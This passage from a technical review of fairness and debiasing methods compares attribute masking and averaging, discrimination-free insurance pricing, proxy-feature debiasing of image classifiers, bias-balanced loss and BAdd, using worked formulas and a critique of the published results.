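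Masking still produced fewer reversals than omission in every network. But this comparison probably favours masking, because the masked network is h* with one input held constant, while the network without the attribute is trained separately and may differ from h* by chance.

The method can fix several attributes at once. When Ghili and colleagues fixed both sex and race on Adult, so that the SVM scored everyone as a black woman, the gap between men and women was 8.3 points and accuracy was 82.4%. When they omitted both attributes instead, the gap was 17.0 points.

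### Averaging over the attribute in economics and insurance

The economists Pope and Sydnor had proposed a closely related method seven years earlier, in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models* (2011). They considered models used to set prices or decide eligibility, where variables such as postcodes and credit scores are contentious because they correlate with race. Their method keeps these variables, estimates the model with the protected attribute included, and then averages the attribute out. They illustrated it with data from a US system that profiles unemployed workers to decide who should get help finding a job. They report that it eliminates proxy effects and predicts better than a model that drops the contentious variables.

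Insurers face the same problem, since EU law prohibits them from using gender to set prices. Lindholm, Richman and colleagues (2022), in *A multi-task network approach for calculating discrimination-free insurance prices*, compare three prices. Let Y be a customer's claims, X the permitted features and D the protected attribute. The best-estimate price uses everything:

μ(X, D) = E[Y | X, D]

The unawareness price leaves D out. It equals an average of the best-estimate prices for the different groups, weighted by how likely each group is given X:

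μ(X) = Σ_d μ(X, d) P(D = d | X)

The discrimination-free price uses weights that do not depend on X:

μ*(X) = Σ_d μ(X, d) P*(d)

The usual choice for P*(d) is each group's share of all customers. Suppose a car costs an insurer 600 euros a year in claims if a man drives it and 400 if a woman does. Men make up 90% of this car's drivers but half of all customers. The unawareness price is 0.9 × 600 + 0.1 × 400 = 580 euros, so a woman who drives this car pays nearly the full male rate. The discrimination-free price is 0.5 × 600 + 0.5 × 400 = 500 euros. The insurer may prefer other weights if the usual ones make total premiums differ from total expected claims, much as τ corrects the overall level of scores in Train Then Mask.

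In the hiring example, averaging over a gives q − 0.5, the same as fixing it at 0.5. In logistic regression, the two operations give different numbers, but both preserve the order within each group. When the model is not separable, neither operation necessarily preserves that order, and the approaches of Lindholm and colleagues and Train Then Mask no longer agree. Suppose that a feature x raises expected claims by x in one group and lowers them by x in the other, and that 70% of customers belong to the first group. The discrimination-free price then varies as 0.7x − 0.3x = 0.4x, which reverses the order within the second group. Lindholm and colleagues would still call this price free of indirect discrimination, because the weights do not use X to infer the group, but it shows latent discrimination by the definition in Train Then Mask.

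*Discrimination-insensitive pricing* (2026) credits Lindholm and colleagues with the first mathematical definitions of direct and indirect discrimination, although Ghili and colleagues had formalised similar definitions four years earlier. *Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* (2025) speaks too strongly for a general statement when it describes the discrimination-free price as removing the attribute's direct and indirect causal effects. Lindholm and colleagues say that causal arguments justify the formula only if claims follow a certain causal structure. They also warn that the formula does not correct for a model that fits one group badly because the data contain few of its members.

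In the *Iowa Law Review*, Prince and Schwarcz suggest that the law could require firms to use this kind of model, which isolates the predictive power of "non-suspect" variables. But firms often do not know their customers' ethnicity, so Lindholm and colleagues designed a network that takes only the permitted features as input and produces one price for each group, which the insurer then averages. The network also learns to predict the attribute, so it can train on customers whose group is unknown. On synthetic data, it was about as accurate as an ordinary network when every group label was available. When many labels were missing, it was much more accurate than an ordinary network trained only on the labelled customers.

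Grabowicz and colleagues reached the same averaging formula from a different goal. They wanted to remove the attribute's influence on predictions while preserving the influence of everything else. They prove that averaging exactly preserves the combined influence of the other features, under a measure that also averages over the groups. On Adult, German Credit and a version of COMPAS with extra racial bias, most competing methods produced smaller gaps between groups than averaging did. But they were significantly less accurate, and they either still used the attribute or changed the influence of the features most correlated with it. All of these tests used logistic regression, which is separable, so they do not show how well averaging works in neural networks.

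Grabowicz and colleagues also found in synthetic data that fairness constraints can create stand-ins for the attribute. The outcome depended on one feature, x₂, which was correlated with the attribute, and not on a second feature, x₁. As they increased the correlation between x₁ and the attribute, methods that constrained group differences gave x₁ increasing influence, because it offset the group difference that x₂ produced and let the methods use x₂ more fully. Averaging did not have this side effect.

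Fixing and averaging both require predictions for combinations that may be rare in the data. If almost no women drive a certain car, the model has to extrapolate to estimate what a woman who drives it would cost. In *When Algorithms Import Private Bias into Public Enforcement*, Altenburger and Ho (2019) studied Pope and Sydnor's method in food-safety inspections, where using consumer data to choose which restaurants to inspect can disproportionately harm Asian restaurants. They found that the method may be of limited use when the groups' features have distinct distributions, and that common machine-learning techniques make the problem worse. Image classifiers trained on CelebA have a similar problem because the dataset contains few blond men.

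### Equal treatment and unequal outcomes

A model that gives the same prediction to everyone with the same permitted features can still give two groups very different results, because the groups may differ in those features. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) shows how general this problem is. In its example, a customer's expected claims equal one permitted feature, which has a correlation of 0.1 with the protected attribute. A second permitted feature, which has a correlation of 0.9 with the attribute, affects only how much claims vary. Once an insurer knows both features, the attribute gives no further information about claims, so charging each customer the value of the first feature seems uncontroversial.

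This price still fails statistical parity, because the first feature is distributed differently in the two groups. It also fails equalized odds, because a customer's actual claims only partly reveal the first feature. Among customers with equal claims, the attribute therefore still helps to predict the price. The price also fails predictive parity, which requires customers who pay the same price to have the same distribution of claims whatever their group. An equalized-odds gap above zero therefore does not prove that a model still uses the attribute, and a method that neutralises the attribute perfectly may not close the gap.

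Ghili and colleagues reply to the objection with a case they call "double unfairness", in which a group outperforms the others despite discrimination. In their invented admissions data, a college accepts three of four applicants from the protected group and two of four from the other group. But the protected applicants have much higher test scores, and the college rejected one of them while accepting an applicant from the other group with an identical record. A method that equalises admission rates would relabel an accepted protected applicant as rejected, or a rejected applicant from the other group as accepted, which would add to the discrimination. Train Then Mask would instead widen the gap in admission rates in the protected group's favour.

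This is a good argument against statistical parity as a general remedy for proxies. Equalized odds would not help the rejected applicant either, since a classifier that copied all of the college's decisions would satisfy it. But the reply does not cover the opposite case, in which a group has worse records because of earlier discrimination. Grabowicz and colleagues consider a bank that sets interest rates by salary when employers have underpaid one racial group. Averaging over race in the bank's model leaves the effect of the lower salaries in place. They recommend estimating what each person's salary would be without the influence of race and using that estimate in the bank's model. This requires a judgment about which features past discrimination has distorted, which cannot be made from the data alone.

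Kilbertus and colleagues show that removing a proxy's effect on a prediction can require using the proxy's real value at prediction instead of a constant. Suppose that a proxy P, such as a person's name, affects another feature X, and that the prediction is λ_P P + λ_X X. If a one-unit change in P changes X by β, it changes the prediction by λ_P + λ_X β. This is zero only if λ_P = −λ_X β, so with β = 0.5 and λ_X = 2 the weight on P has to be −1. With each person's real value of P, the term λ_P P then cancels the effect P has on the prediction through X. Fixing P at the same value for everyone would leave that effect in the prediction.

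## Artificial proxy features attached to the image encoding

Setting an attribute to a fixed value at prediction time is easy when the attribute has its own column in a table. A photograph has no such column, so Zhang and colleagues extend the image encoding with artificial features that represent the attribute. They called the method Proxy Debiasing in a 2022 paper and Shortcut Debiasing in a 2023 revision, which uses nearly the same procedure.

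The method works because neural networks tend to learn simple patterns before complicated ones. Researchers usually try to keep networks from learning shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in training but not in later use. Zhang and colleagues instead supply a shortcut to gender that is simpler than a face, and remove it after training. *Fighting Fire with Fire* (Wen, Qian and colleagues, 2022) uses a related technique called priming, which gives a network an extra input, usually a rough estimate of the right output. In its experiments on image classification and simulated driving, primed networks avoided worse shortcuts. Unlike a proxy feature, the extra input in priming carries information that should affect the output.

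### The naive version

The simpler of the two versions, which Zhang and colleagues call naive, trains on each photograph in four steps:

1. The encoder turns the photograph x into its encoding f(x), which has 512 numbers in ResNet-18.
2. The group label b selects a proxy feature p_b of 100 numbers, all zeros for one gender and all ones for the other.
3. The program joins the proxy feature to the encoding, so the head receives 612 numbers.
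4. The encoder and the head change so as to lower the ordinary task loss.

In symbols, training looks for

min over f and h of L(h({f(x), p_b}), t)

At prediction time, everyone gets the same *intervention feature*, a vector of 100 copies of 0.5. The classifier therefore needs group labels only for training.

If the head is a single linear layer, as in a standard ResNet-18, each class score is a weighted sum of the 612 numbers. The proxy adds zero to that sum for one gender and the total of its 100 weights for the other, so the whole vector amounts to one fixed offset per class for everyone of the second gender. Replacing the vector with 0.5s gives everyone half of that offset. With two classes, this shifts all members of a group by the same amount and leaves their order within the group unchanged.

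### Averaging the input instead of the predictions

Zhang and colleagues derive the intervention feature from the backdoor adjustment, a formula in causal inference. It estimates the effect of one variable on another while removing the influence of a confounder, a third variable that distorts the relation between them. Here the confounder is the proxy feature. If X_T stands for the features of the image that should determine the answer, the formula is

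Pr(T | do(X_T)) = Σ_b Pr(T | X_T, p_b) Pr(p_b)

The "do" marks a variable that someone sets rather than observes. To apply the formula, the designer runs the head once with each group's proxy and averages the predictions, weighting each by its group's share. Lindholm and colleagues average their insurance prices the same way.

To save computation, Zhang and colleagues average the proxies first and run the head only once:

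Pr(T | do(X_T)) ≈ Pr(T | X_T, E_b[p_b])

The papers equate the mean of the probabilities with the probability at the proxy's mean offset, but the two generally differ. Suppose a photograph scores 0.5 for "blond" before the proxy adds 1 for women or subtracts 1 for men. The resulting scores of 1.5 and −0.5 correspond to probabilities of 0.818 and 0.378, whose mean is 0.598. Averaging the offsets first gives zero, which leaves a score of 0.5 and a probability of 0.622.

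The second figure is a normalised geometric mean. The geometric mean of the two probabilities is 0.556 for "blond" and 0.337 for "not blond", and rescaling these to add up to one gives 0.622 again. With a linear head, averaging the proxies always produces this normalised geometric mean, so the only approximation is using it in place of the arithmetic mean. With two classes and two equally weighted groups, both means fall on the same side of 50% because the logistic curve is symmetric, so the approximation changes the classifier's confidence but not its predicted class.

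The weights matter slightly more. About 58% of CelebA's training photographs show women, so the formula gives a vector of 0.58s or 0.42s, depending on which gender is encoded as ones. Zhang and colleagues use the unweighted mean, 0.5. With offsets of +1 and −1, this shifts every score by the same 0.16 for both genders, which changes how often the classifier predicts "blond".

A larger problem is that the formula conditions on X_T, while the head receives f(x), which may also contain bias features. The causal diagram that justifies the formula assumes that the head already relies on the proxy instead of the bias features, but training still has to achieve this.

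### Results on blond hair and attractiveness

Zhang and colleagues tested the naive version on two CelebA tasks with gender as the protected attribute. To see whether the network used the proxy, they defined a measure of proxy dependence, which they call Counter@P:

Counter@P = average over photographs i of | Pr(T = tᵢ | xᵢ, p_male) − Pr(T = tᵢ | xᵢ, p_female) |

It keeps each photograph the same, swaps the proxy, and records how much the probability of the true class changes. In the example above, the change is 0.818 − 0.378 = 0.44.

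| Task | Training | Balanced accuracy | Equalized-odds gap | Proxy dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond hair | Ordinary | 78.77% | 40.82 points | – |
| Blond hair | Naive proxy | 91.53% | 10.09 points | 0.26 |
| Attractiveness | Ordinary | 76.72% | 26.24 points | – |
| Attractiveness | Naive proxy | 77.25% | 24.06 points | 0.01 |

The proxy removed three-quarters of the gap for hair but barely changed it for attractiveness. Since the settings were the same, Zhang and colleagues infer that the attractiveness network did not use the proxy and kept getting gender from the face.

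Two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, but the figure of 0.01 is hard to explain any other way. About 68% of the women and 28% of the men in CelebA are labelled "attractive", so the log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of attractive to unattractive people) differ by 1.7 between the genders. Swapping the proxy changed the average photograph's predicted probability by only 0.01, whereas it would have changed a borderline photograph's by about 0.4 if the proxy had carried all of this difference.

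One weakness of proxy dependence as a measure is that it also varies with the network's confidence. Offsets of +1 and −1 give probabilities 46 points apart when the photograph's own score is 0, but only 1.6 points apart when that score is 5, so a confident network will have a low value even if the offsets are large. This probably matters little for attractiveness, where almost a quarter of the predictions on the balanced test set are wrong, although an overfitted network can be both confident and wrong.

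### Two channels for the same information

The likely cause of the failure is that the face already shows the person's gender. The network then has two sources for the same information, and the loss does not determine which one it uses.

A small linear model shows the problem. Let g(x) be a unit in the encoding that equals +1 for a female face and −1 for a male face, and let the proxy p take the same two values. The score for "blond" is

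s(x) + u·g(x) + v·p

where s(x) depends only on the hair. If the unit always reads the face correctly, g(x) and p are equal for every training photograph, so the loss depends only on the sum u + v. Suppose that a sum of 1 fits the skew best. All of the following solutions then have exactly the same training loss. The proxy dependence is for a photograph with s(x) = 0.

| Weight on face, u | Weight on proxy, v | Score difference in training | Proxy dependence | Score difference after neutralisation |
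|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.23 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 0.46 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.61 | −1 |

Only the third solution does what the designer wants. In linear regression, gradient descent that starts from zero finds the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights, called the minimum-norm solution. Here that is the even split, u = v = 0.5, so half of the gender effect remains after neutralisation.

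The split of the effect between the proxy and the face depends on the proxy's size. If the proxy's values are r times as large as those of the facial unit, the minimum-norm solution gives the proxy r²/(1 + r²) of the effect, so a proxy three times as large carries 90%. A long, simple vector therefore pushes training towards the proxy, but some of the effect always stays with the face. In a real network, the encoder can also enlarge its own gender units during training, so the designer cannot calculate the split in advance.

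The hiring example in the previous section did not have this problem because the hobby score predicted the group much less reliably than a face does. Training favours the proxy only on the few photographs where the image encoding indicates the wrong gender, and a large network can memorise those.

*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) cites a general result that nobody can identify a shortcut from the training data alone, because two causal models can produce the same data but differ in which feature will remain reliable. The designer of a proxy feature also has the group labels. But the naive version uses them only to give the network a second source of group information, and its loss does not favor that source.

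In *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2024; not the Wang of the CIFAR-10S experiment) also attach a fixed vector for each group to the image encoding and replace it with zeros at prediction. They compare their results with those of Shortcut Debiasing, an earlier method by other researchers. Their method meets the same difficulty, and they warn that the network may still learn the shortcut from the image despite the supplied vector. Their vectors form a simplex equiangular tight frame, meaning they have equal lengths and point as far apart as possible. Accuracy fell sharply when they used random vectors of the same dimension instead.

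With a linear head and a bias term, random vectors can generally express the same group offsets as the regular ones, so the loss of accuracy must have another cause. The shape of the vectors may affect which source the network learns to use. The loss could also come from using a vector of zeros as the intervention feature. This works for a tight frame because its vectors add up to zero, which makes the zero vector their average. Random vectors do not add up to zero, so replacing them with zeros can tilt every prediction towards some classes.

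Wang, Sun and colleagues also explain why a group vector should help when the network uses it. In cross-entropy training, an example changes its own class's weights in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives the correct class. If photographs of a blond woman and a blond man both score 0 without a proxy, p is 0.5 for both and they count equally. With offsets of +1 for the woman and −1 for the man, p is 0.73 for her and 0.27 for him, so the man counts 2.7 times as much. The encoder then learns more from bias-conflicting examples, much as if the designer had given them extra weight.

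One step of the derivation in the appendix to *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* wrongly treats e^(x+y) as no larger than e^x + e^y. For x = y = 1, the left side is 7.4 and the right side is 5.4. The conclusion doesn't need that step, because it follows directly from the factor 1 − p, but it does depend on the head starting to use the vector early in training. Wang, Sun and colleagues observed this with their own vectors, but it apparently never happened in the attractiveness network of Zhang and colleagues.

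### Trainable proxies

The full version of the method, which Zhang and colleagues call active, adds a second objective that makes the head respond to the proxy. It also replaces the zeros and ones with vectors that change during training. The 2022 paper sets out the algorithm:

1. Before training, the program creates a trainable vector of 100 numbers for each group, and one random vector called the anchor, which stays the same throughout.
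2. For each batch of 128 photographs, the program attaches the vectors that match the group labels, and updates the encoder and head to lower the task loss.
3. The head then processes each encoding twice, once with the group's proxy and once with the anchor in its place.
4. The program compares the two sets of class scores and updates the proxies and the head to make the proxy more important.
5. When training ends, the program averages the groups' proxies. This average is the intervention feature for every later prediction.

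The comparison in step 4 uses an importance score for each class c:

αᶜ = Y_c(x, p_b) − Y_c(x, anchor)

where Y_c is the head's score for the class before conversion to a probability. Training then looks for

max over P and h of exp(αᵗ) / Σ_c exp(αᶜ)

where P is the set of proxies and t is the true class. Suppose that a blond woman's scores are 2.0 for "blond" and 1.0 for "not blond" with the women's proxy, and 1.2 and 1.4 with the anchor. The importance scores are 0.8 and −0.4, and the objective has a value of 0.77. It rises if the women's proxy shifts the scores further towards "blond".

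The encoder does not change in step 4. If it drops information about gender, it does so only because keeping that information no longer lowers the task loss in step 2.

With a linear head, the image's contribution to αᶜ cancels out because the encoding is the same in both runs. The second objective then depends on the group label and the true class but not on the image, and it trains one offset per class for each group. This would explain why Zhang and colleagues found that the proxy's length made no significant difference in the active version, since a vector of any length can express the same offsets.

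In both papers, the active version had higher proxy dependence and a smaller equalized-odds gap than the naive one on every CelebA task tested. For attractiveness, the gap fell to 5.18 points in the 2023 paper. The smaller gaps support the method. The higher proxy dependence is weaker evidence, because the second objective trains the head to respond to the proxy. High proxy dependence also doesn't guarantee an unbiased result. In the last row of the table above, the proxy carries more than the whole skew, so the face gets a weight of the opposite sign to compensate, and neutralising the proxy leaves a bias in favour of the other gender.

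### The Bayesian argument

The 2023 paper also gives a theoretical argument that the active version learns information about the protected attribute only from the proxy. It starts from Bayes' rule. Since a photograph x shows the person's group b, the probability of class t is

Pr(t | x) = Pr(t | x, b) = [Pr(x | t, b) / Pr(x | b)] × Pr(t | b)

Zhang and colleagues assume that a fair dataset and a skewed one share the same Pr(x | t, b), so blond men, for example, look the same in both and differ only in number. The term Pr(x | b) is the same for every class, so it does not favour any of them. The skew therefore comes from Pr(t | b), the share of each class within the group.

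CelebA's training counts show how much this term matters. For example, a photograph might show sandy hair that is twice as common among blond people as among non-blond people of the same gender. The probability of "blond" is then 39% if the photograph shows a woman, because 24% of the women are blond, but only 4% if it shows a man. With equal numbers of blond and non-blond people in each group, it would be 67% for both.

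Swapping the proxy for the anchor does not change the photograph, so the subtraction in αᶜ removes the terms that involve x and leaves the proxy's own estimate of Pr(t | b). The second objective trains this estimate to match the training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the network will learn the skew from the proxy alone.

The subtraction is exact only if the head adds the proxy's contribution to the encoding's, as a linear head does. A deeper head could combine them in other ways, and αᶜ would then still depend on the photograph. But the main gap is that showing the proxy can carry the skew does not establish the claim that the encoding doesn't carry it.

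### Comparison with bias-balanced loss

The missing step is easier to see in an earlier method that uses the same decomposition. Hong and Yang (2021), in *Unbiased Classification Through Bias-Contrastive and Bias-Balanced Learning*, calculate Pr(t | b) by counting the training labels and add its logarithm to the network's scores during training. If η_c is the network's score for class c, their bias-balanced loss is

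L = −log [ exp(η_t + log Pr(t | b)) / Σ_c exp(η_c + log Pr(c | b)) ]

At prediction time, they drop the added term and use η_c alone. They prove that if η_c gives the correct probabilities for data in which every class is equally common in each group, then the adjusted scores give the correct probabilities for the skewed training data.

With a linear head, the active proxy is a learned version of this offset. Hong and Yang need no anchor, trainable vectors or second objective. Their offset has a fixed size, which solves the identification problem in the linear model. If v is fixed at 1 and the task loss is lowest only when u + v = 1, then u must be 0. The same reasoning would repair the argument of Zhang and colleagues if the second objective actually held the proxy at log Pr(t | b).

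At prediction, bias-balanced loss removes the offset, while the intervention feature leaves its average in place. For the sandy-haired person, removing the offset gives a probability of 67%. Averaging the offsets for men and women gives 14%, because blond people are a minority of both groups in the training data. Each method gives men and women the same probability. Balanced accuracy favours the higher figure because it doesn't depend on how rare blond hair is, whereas accuracy on test data distributed like the training data may favour the lower one.

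Hong and Yang's experiments suggest that an offset of the right size is sometimes enough. For blond hair, bias-balanced loss raised balanced accuracy from 79.0% to 91.1%, and the figures for bias-conflicting examples imply that the equalized-odds gap shrank from 40 points to about 7. Both results are close to the naive proxy's 91.53% and 10.09 points. Neither paper by Zhang and colleagues includes bias-balanced loss in its comparisons.

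The offset did very little for heavy make-up. Balanced accuracy stayed at 76.0%, and accuracy on bias-conflicting examples rose from 55.2% to 57.5%, which is within the margin of error. The implied gap was still 37 points, compared with 42 for ordinary training. The training set had 49,804 women with heavy make-up and only 163 men, according to Hong and Yang's appendix. A network can memorise 163 photographs without learning what make-up looks like on a man, and the task loss then does little to discourage it from using gender. The encoding can therefore retain some of the skew even when the offset fully accounts for it.

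The same appendix raises the question of whether the naive proxy's success with hair was measured on the full CelebA dataset. Hong and Yang removed photographs from CelebA until 92% of the women in the training set were blond, compared with 2% of the men. Their ordinary network then had nearly the same balanced accuracy and gap as Zhang and colleagues' network (78.77% and 40.82 points). Zhang and colleagues describe removing photographs only from UTKFace, but a gap of 40.82 points requires differences between men and women that add up to almost 82 points over the two classes. That is hard to reach on the full CelebA dataset, because non-blond women are the largest group and an ordinary network should classify them well.

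Zhang and colleagues may therefore have used a similar subset. If they did, the genders differed by about 6.4 in their log-odds of blond hair, compared with 1.7 for attractiveness. A skew this strong would produce large updates to the proxy's weights early in training, which could partly explain why the naive proxy worked for hair and not for attractiveness.

### The missing logarithm

As printed, the second objective maximises the average probability that the proxy gives to the true class. That average is highest when the proxy gives a probability of 1 to the majority class for each value of b, so the objective does not hold the proxy at log Pr(t | b).

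Let q be the probability of "blond" that the proxy implies for women, 24% of whom are blond. The average value of the printed objective over all women is

0.24q + 0.76(1 − q) = 0.76 − 0.52q

This is highest at q = 0, where it equals 0.76. At the correct value, q = 0.24, it is only 0.64. The average of the logarithm is

0.24 log q + 0.76 log(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.24. Only the logarithmic version recovers Pr(t | b).

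On the full CelebA data, the printed version would push the proxies of both genders towards "not blond", since most women and most men are not blond. For attractiveness, it would push the women's proxies towards "attractive" and the men's towards "unattractive" without limit. The task loss in step 2 of the algorithm counteracts this, so the proxies should settle somewhere in between, but not necessarily at the right value. If they overshoot, the face's contribution to the prediction has to compensate, as in the last row of the linear example.

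The formula may be shorthand. Programmers usually train classifiers with a standard cross-entropy function, which includes the logarithm, and the paper may have used one for its reported results. Its theoretical argument would still need the corrected formula.

Wang, Sun and colleagues use cross-entropy for a similar term, but it trains the head to predict the group rather than the class from the group's vector. The vector identifies the group perfectly, so with a linear head this loss keeps falling as the offsets grow. It strengthens the head's dependence on the vector, but as with the printed objective of Zhang and colleagues, its target is not Pr(t | b).

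### Evidence about the encoder

The evidence that the encoder stopped learning gender consists of the smaller output gaps and plots of the encodings. Both papers plot encodings from the attractiveness task with t-SNE, a method that arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The encodings of men and women form partly separate regions after ordinary training but overlap after active training. Zhang and colleagues conclude that their method does not learn bias features from the data.

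Groups that overlap in such a plot may still be separable in the full encoding. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that data with strongly separated clusters can produce the same plot as data with arbitrarily weakly separated clusters. *Some Theoretical Limitations of t-SNE* (2026) proves that the method can also put nearly all points in the same place even when they are far apart in the original space. Reducing 512 dimensions to two can hide a direction that separates men from women.

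The usual test is a probe, a classifier like the attacker in Elazar and Goldberg's experiments. Neither paper on proxy features reports one, but *FairSplit* (2026) does. Its method divides an encoding into a part for fair predictions and a part for the sensitive attribute. On encodings from CLIP, a large pretrained image model, a linear probe predicted the attribute from the fair part with only 50% to 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. But a small nonlinear network recovered the attribute from that part in every setting.

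Results from language models give a specific reason for doubt. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (Mendelson and Belinkov, 2021) studied networks that classify whether one sentence follows from another. These networks often rely on a shortcut, predicting "yes" when the two sentences share most of their words. One remedy, called product of experts, trains a weak model on the shortcut and adds its log-probabilities to those of the main network during training. The designer then uses the main network alone. If the weak model received only a group label as input, its log-probabilities would be the log Pr(t | b) of the bias-balanced loss.

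In one such experiment, the score on test pairs designed to defeat the shortcut rose from 38.9% to 65.3%. Yet a linear probe detected word overlap in the main network's encodings with 91.7% accuracy, compared with 88.8% after ordinary training. Most of the other remedies that Mendelson and Belinkov tested also made predictions rely less on a shortcut while making it easier to detect in the encodings. This may be because a network needs to represent a shortcut to detect when it fails.

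Results from sentence pairs may not carry over to faces. If a probe found gender in the image encoding, it would contradict what Zhang and colleagues say about the encoder, but it would not show that the predictions are unfair. A probe that finds nothing can also mislead. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) gives an example in which the same kind of probe on the same language model scores an AUROC of 0.70 on a realistic set of sentences but 0.55, hardly better than guessing, on a smaller sample with fewer references to gender.

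A more direct test would change the signs of gender in a photograph, leave the hair alone, and measure how much the neutralised score changes. *Peel, Don't Whack* reports that researchers increasingly use generative models to make such edits. In the linear example, the score would change by twice the weight u that remains on the face, so it would stay the same only if the proxy had taken over all of the gender effect and no more.

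## Adding the output of an attribute network during training

The proxy features of Zhang and colleagues depend only on the group label, so every woman in the training data gets the same vector. A network trained to recognise the protected attribute produces a different vector for each image, and this vector can serve the same purpose. In *BAdd* ("bias addition", 2024, revised for a workshop in 2025), Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues add this vector to the image encoding instead of appending it.

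### How BAdd works

In this section, h stands for the encoding of an image, not for the head, and b stands for the attribute network's vector, not for the group label. The method has four steps:

1. The designer trains the attribute network to predict the protected attribute from the image, and then leaves it unchanged. Its last layer before the classification supplies b.
2. For each training image, the program adds b to h, number by number. The head computes the class scores W(h + b) + ρ, where W is a matrix of weights and ρ is a constant for each class.
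3. The encoder and the head change so as to lower the ordinary task loss.
4. When training ends, the program drops b and refits W and ρ on h alone, without changing the encoder.

The classifier then predicts from Wh + ρ, without using group labels or the attribute network. With several protected attributes, b is the sum of one vector per attribute.

*BAdd* (Sarridis et al., 2025) names no separate data for the refit in step 4, so the refit presumably uses the same skewed images as the rest of training. That would be risky if h still contained the attribute, because the attribute would still help the head predict the labels. However, the refit is optional according to the paper's supplement, which reports that it takes 20 extra passes through the data and adds less than 1% to accuracy. Without it, a head trained on h + b receives only h, which is equivalent to using a vector of zeros as the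 intervention feature. This removes the average of Wb from every image's scores, but the small gain from refitting suggests that the missing constant rarely changes the predicted class.

The attribute network could also learn the association in reverse and use the target to predict the attribute, because in most of the experiments it was trained on the same skewed images as the main network. In that case, b would contain information that h is supposed to supply. For UTKFace, Sarridis and colleagues used attribute networks trained on another face dataset, which reduces this risk.

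### The loss-spike argument

Sarridis and colleagues use Biased-MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in which each digit usually appears on its own background colour, to explain why ordinary training fails. Once a network has learned to predict the digit from the background, its loss is close to zero on images with the usual colour, and only bias-conflicting images, which have a different colour, produce large updates. These updates weaken the network's reliance on colour, but the network cannot learn the shapes of the digits from a single batch. The loss therefore spikes on the next batch, where nearly all images have the usual colour, and the resulting update restores the reliance on colour.

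Adding b should break this cycle. Images that follow the skew stay well predicted through b even when the encoder changes, so no spike pushes the encoder back towards colour. Updates then come mainly from bias-conflicting images.

Sarridis and colleagues support this with the gradient of the loss. For one image and one weight θ, it is

−(1/σ) · ∂σ/∂θ

where σ is the probability that the network gives to the correct class. They argue that for a misclassified image, σ is small and the second factor is large. That is not generally true, because the derivative of σ with respect to the correct class's score is σ(1 − σ), which is the same for σ = 0.01 and σ = 0.99. But multiplying by 1/σ leaves 1 − σ, the factor that Wang, Sun and colleagues use to explain group vectors, so the conclusion still holds.

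"Mainly" is an overstatement when many more images follow the skew than conflict with it. Suppose one image in 1,000 is bias-conflicting. Before training, when each of the ten digits has a probability of 10%, every image contributes 0.9, so the bias-conflicting one accounts for 0.1% of the total. Once b gives the correct digit a probability of 99.9% for the other 999 images, they contribute 0.001 each, or about 1 in all. The bias-conflicting image also contributes about 1, which is about half of the total.

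An ordinary network that reads colour from the image reaches the same balance, but in BAdd part of the colour prediction comes from a network that does not change. This protection is incomplete because W still changes, and a bias-conflicting batch can weaken the head's use of b.

*BAdd* (2024) plots the spikes over about 12,000 steps of ordinary training. In the workshop version, Sarridis and colleagues trained almost entirely on images that follow the skew and inserted two bias-conflicting batches every 200 steps. With ordinary training, the gradients of the skew-following images spiked after each insertion, while with BAdd they stayed near zero. This shows that b suppresses the spikes, but the schedule was designed to make them visible. In shuffled training with a 99.9% skew and batches of 128, bias-conflicting images would arrive about once every eight batches, usually one at a time, and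 would disturb the network less.

The argument also does not solve the identification problem from the previous section, because the encoder and b can still share the colour effect. BAdd's advantage may come from finishing the attribute network's training before the encoder's begins, which gives the head a clean colour signal from the first step.

### Results on Biased-MNIST

In the test set, each digit appears equally often on each of ten backgrounds, so the scores are balanced accuracies and random guessing gives 10%. The digits come from MNIST, which has 60,000 training images, so at a 99.9% skew only about 60 of them have a background other than the one usually paired with their digit.

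The table includes three competing methods. Learning Not to Learn is a form of adversarial removal. The second combines Hong and Yang's bias-balanced loss with a contrastive loss, which trains the encoder on similarities between pairs of images. FairKL, which also uses a contrastive loss, is the best of the nine competing methods that Sarridis and colleagues tested. The last two rows are variants of BAdd, explained below.

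| Training | 99% skew | 99.5% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.8% | 79.5% | 62.5% | 11.8% |
| Learning Not to Learn | 86.0% | 72.5% | 57.2% | 18.2% |
| Bias-balanced and contrastive | 95.0% | 88.2% | 82.8% | 30.3% |
| FairKL | 97.9% | 97.0% | 96.2% | 90.5% |
| BAdd | 98.1% | 97.3% | 96.3% | 91.7% |
| BAdd with a label vector | 97.4% | 94.8% | 90.1% | 65.4% |
| BAdd with b concatenated | 91.5% | 81.7% | 70.3% | 36.5% |

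At the strongest skew, ordinary training is barely better than guessing, while BAdd classifies over 90% of digits correctly. It leads FairKL by only 1.2 points, with margins of ±0.6 and ±1.5, so the two perform about equally well here.

The score of 30.3% is surprising, because a fixed-size offset solves the identification problem in a linear model. The score varied by 11 points between runs and also involved the contrastive loss, so it is not a clean test of the offset. But it suggests that accounting for the skew correctly is not enough when so few images contradict it.

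BAdd did not reduce accuracy when the skew was weak. As the share of digits on their usual colour rose from 10% to 70%, BAdd's accuracy stayed at 99.3%, while ordinary training's fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. When colour is only weakly related to the digit, b is noise that the head can learn to ignore.

Sarridis and colleagues also tested the encoder directly. They gave each test digit ten different background colours and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting encodings, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. At a 99.9% skew, the average was 0.416 after ordinary training and 0.973 after BAdd, or angles of about 65 and 13 degrees. For proxy features, this is much better evidence than the t-SNE plots, because the test changes only the attribute. It still does not show that the encodings contain no colour information. A probe might find colour in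 the remaining 13 degrees, and we cannot judge how small that angle is without knowing how similar the encodings of different digits are.

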